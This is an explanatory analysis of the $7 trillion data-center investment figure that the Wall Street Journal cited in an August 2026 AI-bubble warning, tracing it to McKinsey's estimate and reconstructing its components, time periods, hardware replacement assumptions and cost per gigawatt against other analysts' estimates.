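# The $7 trillion AI investment figure in the Wall Street Journal's August 2026 bubble warning

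## What the newspaper said and where the $7 trillion comes from

The $7 trillion figure is a projection by the management consulting firm McKinsey & Company of how much the world will need to spend on data centers by 2030. It is not money already spent or a total of companies' announced plans. McKinsey estimated how much computing capacity the world would want by then and how much it would cost to build. The Wall Street Journal used the figure at the start of August 2026 and warned that spending on this scale could badly hurt the economy if artificial intelligence (AI) does not raise productivity enough to justify it.

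AI runs in data centers, which McKinsey describes as specialized facilities for servers, storage devices and network equipment. AI companies need them both to train a model and to run it each time somebody uses it. Building one requires capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on assets that last several years, such as buildings, power equipment and servers, rather than on wages or electricity bills. Much of this money comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, and analysts often add Oracle. In *The data center balance*, an August 2025 article for US state governments, McKinsey expected hyperscalers to account for about 70 percent of the demand for data-center capacity in 2030.

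### The warning

The Journal published its article by 2 August 2026. The account below relies on summaries that Russian news outlets published that afternoon and evening. These are paraphrases in another language, several of them from state media, so they convey the newspaper's argument reasonably well but are unreliable for its exact wording.

*WSJ предупредила об опасности инвестиций в ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, gives the fullest account of the warning. According to the agency, the Journal put data-center construction at $7 trillion over the next four years and said that much spending could do serious damage if productivity growth does not justify the cost. Productivity is output per hour of work, so the spending pays off for the economy as a whole only if AI lets people produce more.

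The agency also relayed the point that investors increasingly borrow to put money into AI, so a burst bubble would hurt the financial system too. If a company uses its own profits to build something that turns out to be worth little, its shareholders take the loss. But if it borrowed the money, its lenders may lose some of it too, and lenders in trouble lend less to everyone else.

RT's *WSJ* (2026) and Life.ru's *WSJ предупредила о риске пузыря ИИ из-за $7 трлн инвестиций* (2026) agree with RIA Novosti on the productivity condition and the danger to finance. Ilyukhin (2026) also agrees, in *Пузырь от инвестиций в ИИ скоро может лопнуть*, written for Vesti, the state broadcaster's news site. Unlike RIA Novosti, all three name McKinsey as the source of the $7 trillion figure.

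RT and Life.ru both link to the Journal's article, whose web address contains the words "stock market bubbles recovery", so AI data centers were probably one case in a wider article about bubbles and how markets recover from them. The other details the outlets reported fit this reading. According to Life.ru, the Journal argued that the small technology bubbles of recent years did the economy no serious harm because they involved little credit. Its example was the South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, whose shares fell by more than 12 percent in June as investors grew nervous about AI. *WSJ* (2026), in the Russian business magazine Vneshneekonomicheskie Svyazi, adds that the shares had first risen sharply, and that their fall pulled down the national stock index and briefly halted trading. The financial system withstood the fall. So far, as RT also reported, gains in other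 sectors have offset the swings in AI shares.

Life.ru names one person whom the Journal interviewed, the strategist Russell Napier. According to its summary, Napier thinks the banks are sturdy enough to leave room for new waves of investment even if particular markets fall sharply. Vneshneekonomicheskie Svyazi carried what looks like the same remark, but credited it to unnamed specialists. In its version, the banks can absorb such shocks, but observers worry that credit will therefore be available to inflate another bubble. The two versions are compatible, but the speaker sounds optimistic only in the first.

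The headlines made the warning stronger. Ilyukhin's headline has the bubble bursting "soon", but in the text he gives no date and says only that the AI market could become a bubble if productivity disappoints. The business magazine's headline refers to financial collapse, and RIA Novosti's refers to a bubble that will bring down the market. Govorit Moskva, a Moscow radio station, reported the *WSJ* as saying that a large crash will come sooner or later. The station may not have invented this, because RIA Novosti's extract opens with a line saying roughly that the bubble will one day burst and pull the whole market down with it. An ellipsis follows that line, and without the surrounding text it could be a forecast about AI or a remark on how bubbles usually end.

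RIA Novosti added an item at the end of its report that was not part of the Journal's argument. In early July, the US news outlet NOTUS had reported that staff analysts at the US Treasury saw a high risk to the American economy if an AI bubble collapsed.

### From $6.7 trillion to $7 trillion

The $7 trillion figure comes from McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, an article in the firm's own magazine. McKinsey's *Data center demands* dates the article to 28 April 2025. The article's total is $6.7 trillion, of which $5.2 trillion is for AI and $1.5 trillion for ordinary computing. McKinsey rounds this to "nearly $7 trillion" in the text and drops the "nearly" in the subtitle, which describes a $7 trillion race to scale data centers. Rounding to the nearest trillion is reasonable and adds $300 billion, or about 4.5 percent.

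McKinsey's figure is an estimate of the investment data centers would require to keep pace with projected demand for computing power, so it would be smaller if demand were lower. The firm named two main uncertainties, which were whether companies get real value out of AI and how far better chips and models reduce the computing that AI needs. For the AI part alone, it gave a low case of $3.7 trillion and a high case of $7.9 trillion. Adding up company plans would apparently have produced a smaller total, since McKinsey found that investment lagged demand. In dozens of interviews with clients, it heard that chief executives were reluctant to build at the maximum because they could not see far enough ahead.

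Later versions dropped some of this caution. In its August 2025 article for state governments, McKinsey wrote that companies *will* invest almost $7 trillion by 2030. McKinsey's March 2026 article, *The $7 trillion data center build-out*, softened the verb and rounded the number, saying that global spending on data centers "could reach" $7 trillion by 2030. *Data centers*, a mid-2026 McKinsey blog post about energy, repeats this and cites the March article.

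RT's sentence about the estimate is close to a translation of the March 2026 wording, so the Journal may have taken the number from there rather than from the original. The March article doesn't separate AI from other computing or show a calculation. McKinsey may have updated the estimate or reused it, but readers can check only the April 2025 version.

IT Brew's *Is $7 trillion really the magic number to get AI data centers* (2025), a trade-press report from the following month, first assigns the whole sum to AI data centers, then gives the correct split a paragraph later. More than a fifth of McKinsey's total is for other kinds of computing, so anyone who reads the Journal's warning as being about AI spending alone makes the same mistake.

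### What McKinsey sells

McKinsey earns its money by advising governments and companies, including those in the data-center industry. In the April 2025 article, the firm sorts investors into five types, from construction companies to AI developers, and sets out opportunities, challenges and solutions for each. The March 2026 article is for makers of transformers, switchgear and cooling systems. It ends by warning that suppliers who wait for a formal request for bids may be too late to win the work. In the energy post, McKinsey cites conversations with clients as evidence that doubts about lasting AI demand have faded.

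A firm in this position gains from a large estimate because it gives clients a reason to act and to ask for advice. That is a reason to check the estimate, though it does not show that McKinsey inflated it. IT Brew asked two data center executives about the figure. Wes Cummins, chief executive of Applied Digital, called it "on the high end", mainly because it is difficult to build so fast and find enough power. Steven Lim of NTT Global Data Centers did his own calculations and thought it "not out of bounds" if demand held up, but he wondered whether there would be enough skilled labor and whether tariffs would be an obstacle. The investment bank Goldman Sachs notes that market commentary has prominently featured estimates of $4 trillion to $8 trillion over five years. McKinsey's total is in the upper half of that range.

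McKinsey's tone on the risk of overbuilding has varied with its audience. In April 2025 it wrote that overinvestment could leave owners with stranded assets, facilities that cannot earn back their cost, and that underinvestment meant falling behind. *Maximizing every dollar in the data center race* (2025), a July newsletter about returns for investors, called overbuilding "not much of a risk at all". A few weeks later McKinsey told state governments that some hyperscalers had paused or pulled back from large projects, listed potential oversupply among the possible reasons, and advised them to settle early who would share responsibility for unfinished sites.

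The July newsletter and the Journal's warning thus draw nearly opposite conclusions from the same number. McKinsey argues that spare capacity will fill up. It expects better techniques to cut the computing needed to train a model, but it also expects cheaper computing to attract new models, new uses and smaller customers, much as cheaper broadband and mobile data made possible businesses that nobody had foreseen. It is plausible that the capacity will be used, but that leaves open whether those who paid for it will get their money back, or how long that will take. The Journal was concerned about them and their lenders.

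### Four years, five years or six

The accounts also disagree about the period in which the money is to be spent.

| Who and when | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, April 2025 | $6.7 trillion, "nearly $7 trillion" | by 2030 |
| McKinsey, July 2025 | $7 trillion | the next five years |
| McKinsey, August 2025 | "almost $7 trillion" | by 2030 |
| McKinsey, March 2026 | $7 trillion | by 2030 |
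| RT, August 2026 | $7 trillion | by 2030 |
| RIA Novosti, August 2026 | $7 trillion | the next four years |

Govorit Moskva also uses the four-year wording, while Life.ru and Vesti match RT. Most likely, somebody counted from August 2026 to the end of 2030, a little over four years, and assigned the whole total to that period. It could have been the Journal or a translator. RIA Novosti includes the phrase in a passage it presents as a quotation, which is weak evidence that it came from the Journal. The four-year wording treats money that companies had already spent in 2025 and the first half of 2026 as future spending, which makes the yearly pace look faster than McKinsey had projected.

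McKinsey's own "five years" is also loose, since its projection seems to cover six calendar years, 2025 through 2030. The industry measures data centers by the power they can draw, because power limits how many chips can run there. McKinsey gives this in gigawatts, or billions of watts, and compares a future site of five to ten gigawatts with the average power draw of New York City. In the chart that accompanies the estimate, McKinsey puts the world's AI capacity at 44 gigawatts in 2025 and 156 in 2030, a rise of 112, but gives the capacity added over the period as 124. Allowing for rounding, the two figures are consistent only if the 13 gigawatts added during 2025 are counted as well.

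Whatever the exact count, the figure is a total for several years of spending. Zegeye, Sachdeva and colleagues, writing for McKinsey's industrials practice, describe the outlays as cumulative, and McKinsey's *The data center dividend* equates the $6.7 trillion with roughly 1 percent of world GDP a year (GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year).

People who reuse the figure do not always distinguish a multi-year total from an annual one. MUFG's *AI Capex Demands Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025), a chart from the Japanese bank, compares McKinsey's $5.2 trillion for AI with the GDP of the ten largest economies and shows that it is bigger than all but those of the United States and China. Germany's GDP, the third largest, is $4.7 trillion, but that is one year's output, while McKinsey's $5.2 trillion covers about six years of spending.

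### Sam Altman's $7 trillion

A different $7 trillion figure came before McKinsey's, and it also became public through The Wall Street Journal. In February 2024 the newspaper reported, citing unnamed sources, that Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, wanted $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a chip-making venture. According to Fortune (2024), the plan was for OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers to build chip factories, called foundries, together. Two days later, a second article from Fortune (2024) added that Altman was talking to investors including the government of the United Arab Emirates, and calculated that $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023.

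The sum prompted talk of a bubble even then. The headline of *AI chip race* (2024), by the German broadcaster DW, mentioned fears of a "huge financial bubble".

The two numbers are similar in size but measure different things. Altman's was the reported target of one fundraising effort for chip factories. McKinsey's, published more than a year later, is a projection of the worldwide cost of building and equipping data centers. The Russian outlets that give a source for the August 2026 figure all name McKinsey, so the figure does not come from Altman's plan.

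### Chips, depreciation and free cash flow

Well over half of McKinsey's total is for computing hardware. For AI, the main hardware is the accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Accelerators go out of date much faster than the buildings that house them, and the estimate allows for replacing them every four years, according to McKinsey's notes, which MUFG reprinted under its chart.

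Short-lived equipment makes it harder to tell from a company's accounts how the spending is going. A company spreads the price of a chip over its expected working life instead of charging it all against profit in the year of purchase. The yearly charge is called depreciation. If a company pays $40 billion now for accelerators that it expects to last four years, equal yearly charges come to only $10 billion. Its profits can look healthy while its cash is running out. If the chips turn out to be useful for only three years, the company has been reporting too small a cost.

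Free cash flow, which is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure, shows the strain sooner. If the same company takes in $50 billion from its operations in the year it buys the chips, and has no other capital expenditure, its free cash flow is $10 billion. If the chips had cost $60 billion, its free cash flow would be minus $10 billion, and it would have to draw on its savings, sell shares or borrow. According to RIA Novosti, the Journal expected borrowing for AI investment to spread the damage from a burst bubble into the financial system.

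## Establishing what the estimate counts

According to McKinsey, the $1.5 trillion of the estimate that covers ordinary computing includes web hosting, email, file storage and the software companies use to plan their operations. These jobs run well on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in every computer, so they do not need accelerators. The AI part of the estimate is $5.2 trillion, so treating the whole $6.7 trillion as AI spending overstates it by 29 percent. Using the rounded $7 trillion overstates it by 35 percent.

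The $5.2 trillion covers more than generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. McKinsey expects AI to make up about 70 percent of demand for data-center capacity in 2030. It expects generative AI to make up about 40 percent of total demand, or a little over half of AI's share. If spending followed capacity, which is a crude assumption, generative AI would account for around $3 trillion.

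A related model that McKinsey made for the British government suggests what the rest is. According to the UK Government's *Compute evidence annex*, McKinsey used forecasts of Nvidia's chip shipments to estimate worldwide demand for AI-ready servers, then labeled the demand that generative AI did not account for "other accelerated" computing. That category therefore covers anything else people run on accelerators, presumably including medical image analysis and climate modeling.

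### Who receives the money

McKinsey divides the total among three groups of suppliers. Builders are the property developers, design firms and construction companies that acquire land and put up the buildings. Energizers provide electricity, cooling, electrical equipment and network connections. Technology developers and designers make the chips, memory and servers.

| Recipient | AI | Ordinary computing | Both |
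|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | $0.8 trillion | $0.1 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| Energizers | $1.3 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Technology developers and designers | $3.1 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $4.2 trillion |
| Sum of the rows | $5.2 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $6.6 trillion |
| Stated total | $5.2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $6.7 trillion |

The entries for ordinary computing add up to $100 billion less than the stated total. McKinsey seems to have rounded each entry to the nearest $100 billion, which is enough to explain the gap.

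Hardware accounts for 60 percent of AI investment but nearly 80 percent of investment in ordinary computing. McKinsey does not say why. A likely reason is that ordinary computing grows more slowly, so more of its budget goes to replacing old servers in existing buildings.

In August 2025 McKinsey published a more detailed breakdown of the full total. Servers account for about $3.5 trillion, storage and electrical and mechanical equipment for $0.8 trillion each, labor for $0.6 trillion, power generation for $0.4 trillion, and building shells and sites for $0.3 trillion. Land and network infrastructure cost about $0.1 trillion each. The energizers' share is $1.3 trillion in this breakdown, compared with $1.5 trillion in April. Rounding can explain most but not quite all of the difference, so McKinsey probably moved or revised some items while keeping the same total.

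### What the money buys

A McKinsey chart that MUFG reprinted also divides the AI part by type of asset: $3.3 trillion for IT equipment, $1.6 trillion for data-center infrastructure and $0.3 trillion for power. These numbers seem hard to reconcile with the table above, where hardware makers receive only $3.1 trillion and energizers receive $1.3 trillion.

The asset breakdown groups some items differently. It counts network gear as IT equipment, though McKinsey otherwise assigns it to the energizers. Its power category includes only power plants and transmission lines. On-site cooling systems and electrical equipment apparently count as infrastructure, along with the land and the building.

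McKinsey does not publish a reconciliation, but the numbers fit if about $0.2 trillion of the energizers' money is for network gear. Moving that amount to hardware raises the hardware total from $3.1 trillion to $3.3 trillion and leaves $1.1 trillion for the energizers. Subtracting $0.3 trillion for power plants and transmission leaves $0.8 trillion for cooling and electrical equipment, and adding the builders' $0.8 trillion brings infrastructure to $1.6 trillion. On this reading, on-site power and cooling equipment is half of the infrastructure cost, which is consistent with the 47 to 58 percent of non-IT data-center spending reported in McKinsey's *Beyond compute*. The weak point is the assumed $0.2 trillion for network gear, because the August breakdown shows only about $0.1 trillion, and that includes ordinary computing.

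Other estimates put hardware's share of spending near or above McKinsey's 60 to 63 percent for AI. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) prices a typical 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for IT equipment. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues against extending chip tariffs to data centers in *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026). It cites market research that puts hardware at 78 percent of all data-center spending in 2024, including 10 percent for networking. These shares are only loosely comparable, because McKinsey includes power plants, which lower its hardware share, and replacement accelerators, which raise it.

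McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* says that worldwide investment excluding IT hardware may exceed $1.7 trillion through 2030. That figure is far smaller than $7 trillion because it leaves out hardware, so it is not a lower forecast of the same spending.

### Chips or chip factories

McKinsey's wording does not make it entirely clear whether the $3.1 trillion for hardware makers is what data-center owners pay for chips and servers or what the chip makers themselves must invest in factories. McKinsey first writes that the money "will go to" these companies, which makes them the recipients. It later describes more than $3 trillion as their own "investment needs" and advises them to expand fabrication capacity. McKinsey's *Who's funding the AI data center boom?* also lists chip firms among the investors funding the boom.

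The details suggest that the estimate counts purchases of equipment. McKinsey lists GPUs, CPUs, memory, servers and rack hardware as this group's key investments, and these companies sell all of them. The August breakdown has lines for servers and storage but none for factories. McKinsey also allows for replacing accelerators every four years, which makes sense only for a company that owns and uses them.

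The size of the sum also suggests that the $3.1 trillion is not all for factories. Fortune calculated in 2024 that $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales, which implies sales of about $540 billion in 2023. Spread over six years, $3.1 trillion is a little over $500 billion a year. If all of that went to factories, chip makers would be investing nearly as much as their entire 2023 sales every year, for AI alone. Sales have grown since then, but no industry could sustain that level of investment for long.

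Adding factories would also count some of the money twice, because the price of a chip already helps pay for the factory that made it. IoT Analytics' *Data center infrastructure market* describes how data-center spending passes in this way to equipment makers and then to the makers of their components. Goldman Sachs avoids this double counting in *Tracking Trillions* by starting from analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's data-center revenue, which value chips at the price the buyer pays.

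It is less clear whether the estimate counts chips that a cloud company designs for itself, such as Google's TPUs. McKinsey lists "custom silicon" among the investments of data-center operators, whose spending it did not quantify. But its notes on the asset breakdown refer to AI accelerators in general, which would include these chips. The estimate most likely counts the finished chips but not the cost of designing them.

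### Which companies pay

McKinsey's estimate starts from demand, so it covers spending by whoever builds the capacity. That includes hyperscalers, firms that rent out accelerators, AI developers, other businesses, governments, and colocation companies, which rent space and power to customers who bring their own servers. McKinsey does not name the companies that will spend the money or say how much each would contribute.

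Besides the three investor groups in the table, McKinsey's April article describes two more, operators (such as hyperscalers and colocation companies) and AI architects (who develop models). It marks the capital expenditure of both as "not included in this analysis", which could easily mislead a reader into thinking that Amazon's and Microsoft's data centers are missing from the $6.7 trillion. The article adds to the confusion by calling hyperscalers "builders" in one passage and operators in another.

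Suppose a cloud company builds a data center, paying a construction firm for the building, a manufacturer for the transformers and Nvidia for the accelerators. McKinsey's total includes all three payments because the recipients belong to the three groups it quantified. The total excludes any further spending by the cloud company, such as on automation or software.

Adding up assets this way also keeps the total independent of how companies finance them. Van Nieuwerburgh says hyperscalers increasingly lease data centers or own them through joint ventures, which separates the users of computing power from the owners of the equipment. The building costs the same either way, but under a lease another company pays for it and takes on part of the risk.

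CCIA attributes roughly 60 percent of the U.S. building program to hyperscalers that fund themselves, 30 percent to independent developers and AI-focused operators such as CoreWeave, and the remaining 10 percent to other businesses and colocation companies. CCIA gives no source for these shares, but they are close to the 2024 pattern, when four hyperscalers accounted for about two-thirds of worldwide data-center spending, according to IoT Analytics. Governments probably account for a small share of the spending. The UK Government reports that in McKinsey's British model, the public sector accounts for only 3 to 4 percent of the country's AI demand in 2035.

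Some retellings narrow what the figure covers. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 wrote in *Kobeissi：到2030年美国大型数据中心数量或增长两倍多* (2026) that technology companies would invest about $7 trillion by 2030. The sentence follows a count of large American data centers and omits that the sum is worldwide and that utilities and property developers may pay for part of it.

### The American share

McKinsey expects more than 40 percent of the spending to take place in the United States. CCIA gives McKinsey's projection for the country as $2.7 trillion from 2025 to 2030, which is 40 percent of $6.7 trillion. If AI's share is the same there as worldwide, about $2.1 trillion of that would be for AI. McKinsey has not published a figure for American AI investment, but this estimate is less than a third of the $7 trillion.

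The 40 percent share for the United States may be low. It roughly matches the country's share of existing capacity, which McKinsey puts at 36 of the world's 83 gigawatts in 2025. But about half of the capacity added worldwide that year was American, according to McKinsey's *The future of AI and trade*. The accounting firm PwC also expects the country to receive nearly half of worldwide spending through 2050, according to *AI infrastructure investment projected to top $31T by 2050* (Revell, 2026, Fox Business).

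These shares are based on where the data centers are located. Much of the money goes to other countries, because Taiwan makes the chips and the United States, by CCIA's count, imports more than 95 percent of its servers. If building stopped, Asian manufacturers would lose many of the orders, and the owners of the American sites would bear the losses on equipment they had already bought. American hyperscalers would also lose money on the data centers they own in other countries.

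### What McKinsey leaves out

McKinsey excludes software and IT services, such as operating systems and the programs that manage a data center, because they require relatively little capital expenditure, according to the notes MUFG reprinted. It also excludes the cost of local distribution lines because it expects most AI data centers to be large enough to connect directly to the transmission grid.

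A bigger omission is research, including the development of new models and algorithms. McKinsey says its estimate probably undercounts the capital needed, because what operators and AI architects invest in computing power is hard to separate from their wider research and development budgets. That is a fair point about the total cost of AI, but the $6.7 trillion already includes the hyperscalers' spending on buildings and servers, so adding that spending would count it twice.

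The estimate also excludes running costs, as any total of capital expenditure does. Electricity is the largest of these, making up 60 to 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, according to McKinsey. For a rented facility in one of eastern China's main hubs, McKinsey calculates that utilities account for 55 percent of the lifetime cost of building and running it, excluding servers. The owner has to cover these bills from revenue before it can start to recover the investment.

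McKinsey counts the wages of the people who build data centers, as part of the $0.6 trillion for labor, but not the wages of the staff who later run them.

### Five purchases

The table applies these boundaries to five things that a company might pay for.

| Purchase | Counted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A GPU server for a cloud company | Yes | AI hardware |
| A gas turbine | Yes, if it is for a data center; unclear if other customers share it | Power generation |
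| The salary of a researcher who trains models | No | Research and development |
| A bank's ordinary server | Probably | Hardware for ordinary computing |
| A chip factory | No, on the likelier reading | The price of the chips already helps to pay for it |

The total can include spending on the same GPU server more than once. McKinsey assumes that companies replace accelerators after four years, so if a company buys a server in 2025, the total also includes the new accelerators it buys in 2029. PwC's *Data centre outlook* similarly assumes a new round of spending every four to six years. Part of the $5.2 trillion therefore maintains existing capacity rather than expanding it.

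Whether the total includes a gas turbine depends on who uses the electricity. A turbine at the data center itself is clearly included, and these are becoming common. McKinsey's *Powering AI* reports a survey of power-industry leaders in which nearly 60 percent expected permanent on-site generation by 2030, and most of those planning on-site power expected to rely on gas. But a utility may build a plant because of data centers and also sell electricity to factories and homes. McKinsey argues that such plants would find other customers if AI demand slowed. It does not explain how much of a shared plant's cost it assigns to data centers.

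The total certainly includes the bank's server if it is in rented space. If the bank keeps it in its own building, the evidence is mixed. The British model includes data centers that businesses own, and it bases ordinary demand on worldwide CPU shipments, which would include the bank's server. But McKinsey attributes its 83 gigawatts of existing capacity to hyperscalers and colocation companies. That nearly equals the 82 gigawatts of total demand in 2025 used for the $6.7 trillion estimate, so almost none of that demand would come from servers that other businesses house themselves.

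## Recomputing the total from its assumptions

McKinsey has published enough inputs and results for a reader to roughly rebuild its $5.2 trillion AI estimate, though it has not published the full model. It forecasts global demand for computing and converts that into gigawatts of data-center capacity. It then multiplies the new capacity by the cost per gigawatt and adds the cost of replacing old accelerators.

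### From computing to gigawatts

The *Compute evidence annex* from DSIT (2025), the UK's technology department, gives the clearest account of how McKinsey forecasts demand, though it describes a related model built for Britain. McKinsey estimated each kind of demand separately. For businesses, it started from the value AI could create in each industry, estimated how much firms would spend on generative AI, and divided that spending by the running cost of a watt of computing to get the power needed. If a watt costs $10 a year to run, for example, $10 billion of yearly spending implies one gigawatt. For consumers, McKinsey multiplied the number of daily chatbot exchanges by the computing each one needs. For training, it took the known costs of companies such as OpenAI and extended their past growth.

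The worldwide model probably works similarly. McKinsey lists its sources only as Nvidia's investor reports, its own demand model, and reports from the research firms Gartner and IDC. In the baseline scenario, total demand for capacity rises from 82 gigawatts in 2025 to 219 in 2030. AI demand grows from 44 to 156 gigawatts, or about 29 percent a year, and demand for ordinary computing grows from 38 to 64.

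McKinsey also gives the AI capacity added each year, which rises from 13 gigawatts in 2025 to 31 in 2030 and totals 124 (125 in the article's text). That total includes 2025, so the world had about 31 gigawatts of AI capacity (44 minus 13) when the six-year period began.

That starting point looks high. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates that all the AI chips sold by the major manufacturers through the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overhead. McKinsey's figure for that year is 44 gigawatts. The *2026 Global Data Center Outlook*, from the property firm JLL, puts AI at about a quarter of data-center workloads in 2025, while McKinsey puts it at more than half. McKinsey may define AI capacity more broadly or include unmet demand. A lower starting point would not necessarily make the total smaller. There would be fewer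 old chips to replace, but reaching 156 gigawatts by 2030 would take more new building.

### Why the cost per gigawatt falls

McKinsey calculated the cost of AI capacity for three levels of demand. Dividing each total by the gigawatts added gives a cost per gigawatt that falls as the build-out grows. The asset breakdown that MUFG reprinted shows which part of the cost accounts for the decline.

| | Constrained | Baseline | Accelerated |
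|---|---|---|---|
| AI capacity added | 78 GW | 125 GW | 205 GW |
| Total cost | $3.7 trillion | $5.2 trillion | $7.9 trillion |
| Cost per added GW | $47 billion | $42 billion | $39 billion |
| of which infrastructure | $13 billion | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| of which IT equipment | $33 billion | $26 billion | $23 billion |
| of which power | $3 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |

The parts do not add up exactly because McKinsey rounded them to the nearest $100 billion. Even so, buildings and power cost about the same per gigawatt in every scenario, and the whole decline comes from IT equipment.

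Replacement spending probably explains why the cost per added gigawatt is lower in a larger build-out. The four-year replacement cycle also applies to accelerators at sites that existed before 2025. Replacing those costs about the same whether the world adds 78 gigawatts or 205, so a larger build-out spreads that cost over more new capacity.

A rough calculation supports this. On a four-year cycle, owners replace the 31 gigawatts of older chips by 2028. They then replace the 13 gigawatts installed in 2025 and, if additions grow steadily, about 16 gigawatts installed in 2026. Replacements total 60 gigawatts, ignoring the few chips old enough to need replacing twice. With 125 gigawatts of new capacity, the baseline needs hardware for 185 gigawatts. McKinsey's $3.3 trillion for IT equipment is then about $18 billion per gigawatt.

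If all three scenarios include 60 gigawatts of replacements, the same price implies $2.5 trillion of hardware in the constrained case and $4.7 trillion in the accelerated case. McKinsey's figures are $2.6 trillion and $4.7 trillion.

The match may look slightly better than it is, because the calculation uses the same cost for replacing a gigawatt of accelerators as for buying a gigawatt of complete new equipment. If replacement costs only 70 percent as much, the estimates are off by about $0.2 trillion in each direction. Even then, replacement explains most of the decline. The alternative explanation, that buyers get a 30 percent discount on hardware for ordering more, is hard to believe in a market with chronic shortages.

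In this reconstruction, replacement accounts for about $1.1 trillion, a fifth of the AI total. Excluding later replacements, a new gigawatt of capacity costs about $33 billion: $18 billion for hardware, $13 billion for the building and its equipment, and $2 billion to $3 billion for power plants and transmission.

The power figure is easier to check. According to McKinsey's notes to the MUFG chart, generation and transmission cost $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion per gigawatt. For 125 gigawatts, that gives $275 billion to $400 billion, consistent with the stated $0.3 trillion. The midpoint of the per-gigawatt range also gives totals that round to the stated figures for the other two scenarios.

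### Comparing the cost with other estimates

Other estimates are most fairly compared with McKinsey's implied cost of a new gigawatt before replacements. Most of them also leave out power plants, and excluding those from McKinsey's figure lowers it to about $31 billion per gigawatt.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. Cooling and other overhead also use electricity, so a site that draws one gigawatt in total can run fewer servers, and Epoch AI puts its cost at around $30 billion.

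The brokerage Bernstein has published several estimates of the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity, most of them for a particular generation of Nvidia chips. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported its estimate of $35 billion for the Blackwell generation, compared with Nvidia's own figure of $50 billion to $60 billion. By June 2026 Bernstein had raised the Blackwell estimate to $40.5 billion and put the next generation, Vera Rubin, at $47.3 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (2026). Memory was a large part of the increase. Bernstein expected the price of the fast memory in these chips to rise from about $17 to $53 per gigabyte by 2027.

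Four months later, Bernstein had revised some of these estimates. 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026) reported a new range of $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion for a 1 GW data center, with Vera Rubin at the top and a chip designed by OpenAI at the bottom. Bernstein had cut its estimated price for a rack, a cabinet holding 72 of Nvidia's chips, from $9.1 million to $7.52 million.

| Estimate | Cost per GW, without power plants | What it covers |
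|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, April 2025 | about $31 billion | Implied by the baseline, before replacements |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | $44 billion | Server power |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | about $30 billion | Total facility power |
| Bernstein, November 2025 | $35 billion | Blackwell |
| Goldman Sachs, April 2026 | about $42 billion | Implied by its prices for Rubin chips and buildings |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | $47.3 billion | Vera Rubin |
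| Bernstein, October 2026 | $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion | Several chip types |

The Goldman Sachs figure comes from the assumptions in *Tracking Trillions*. At $80,500 for a chip that draws 3,000 watts, a gigawatt of computing costs about $27 billion, and the building adds $15 billion, for a total of about $42 billion. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), gives a lower estimate. It puts the cost of a Blackwell rack at $4.5 million, including its share of the land, building and cooling. Bernstein's 2025 figures imply about 5,900 racks per gigawatt, so a gigawatt would cost about $27 billion with the building included.

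Announced projects are a poorer guide, because companies rarely explain what the headline sum includes. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes OpenAI's Stargate as a $500 billion program that should exceed nine gigawatts by 2029, or roughly $55 billion per gigawatt. McKinsey reports that SoftBank has pledged up to €75 billion for five gigawatts in France. That is €15 billion per gigawatt, so the sum probably excludes most of the chips, which others would buy.

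McKinsey's unit cost is therefore toward the low end, but how low depends on whether its 125 gigawatts measure total facility power or server power alone. With Epoch AI's costs in place of McKinsey's, the same capacity and replacements come to about $5.3 trillion in the first case and $7.6 trillion in the second. McKinsey does not say which it means. Its British model counts server power, and so does its 2026 forecast for the United States, where McKinsey converts 84 gigawatts of new IT load into about 120 gigawatts of total demand. But the $5.2 trillion includes less for power than the $0.4 trillion or more it would have cost with overhead added at the American rate, so McKinsey either meant total power or left the overhead out.

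### Changing one assumption at a time

The reconstruction also shows roughly how much each assumption matters. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest at their baseline values.

| Assumption changed | New value | AI total |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $5.2 trillion |
| Accelerators last three years | instead of four | $6.1 trillion |
| Accelerators last six years | instead of four | $4.7 trillion |
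| Hardware prices | 17 percent lower | $4.6 trillion |
| Hardware prices | 17 percent higher | $5.8 trillion |
| Building costs | $20 billion per GW instead of $13 billion | $6.1 trillion |
| Power needed for the same AI work in 2030 | 20 percent lower | $4.2 trillion |
| Use of AI in 2030 | 20 percent higher | $6.2 trillion |

Shortening chip life adds more to the total than lengthening it removes. On a three-year cycle, owners replace the oldest chips twice by 2030 and also replace everything they installed in 2025, 2026 and 2027. In *Tracking Trillions*, Goldman Sachs calls chip life the most influential assumption. But its published test keeps chip purchases fixed and changes only yearly depreciation, so it cannot measure how much purchases would change.

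A useful life of four years may be too short. Goldman Sachs found that rental prices for two older Nvidia chips, the A100 and H100, suggested useful lives of five or six years or more, but it added that a shortage of computing capacity might be holding those prices up. If so, the chips could lose their value quickly once supply caught up, when their owners would most need the income.

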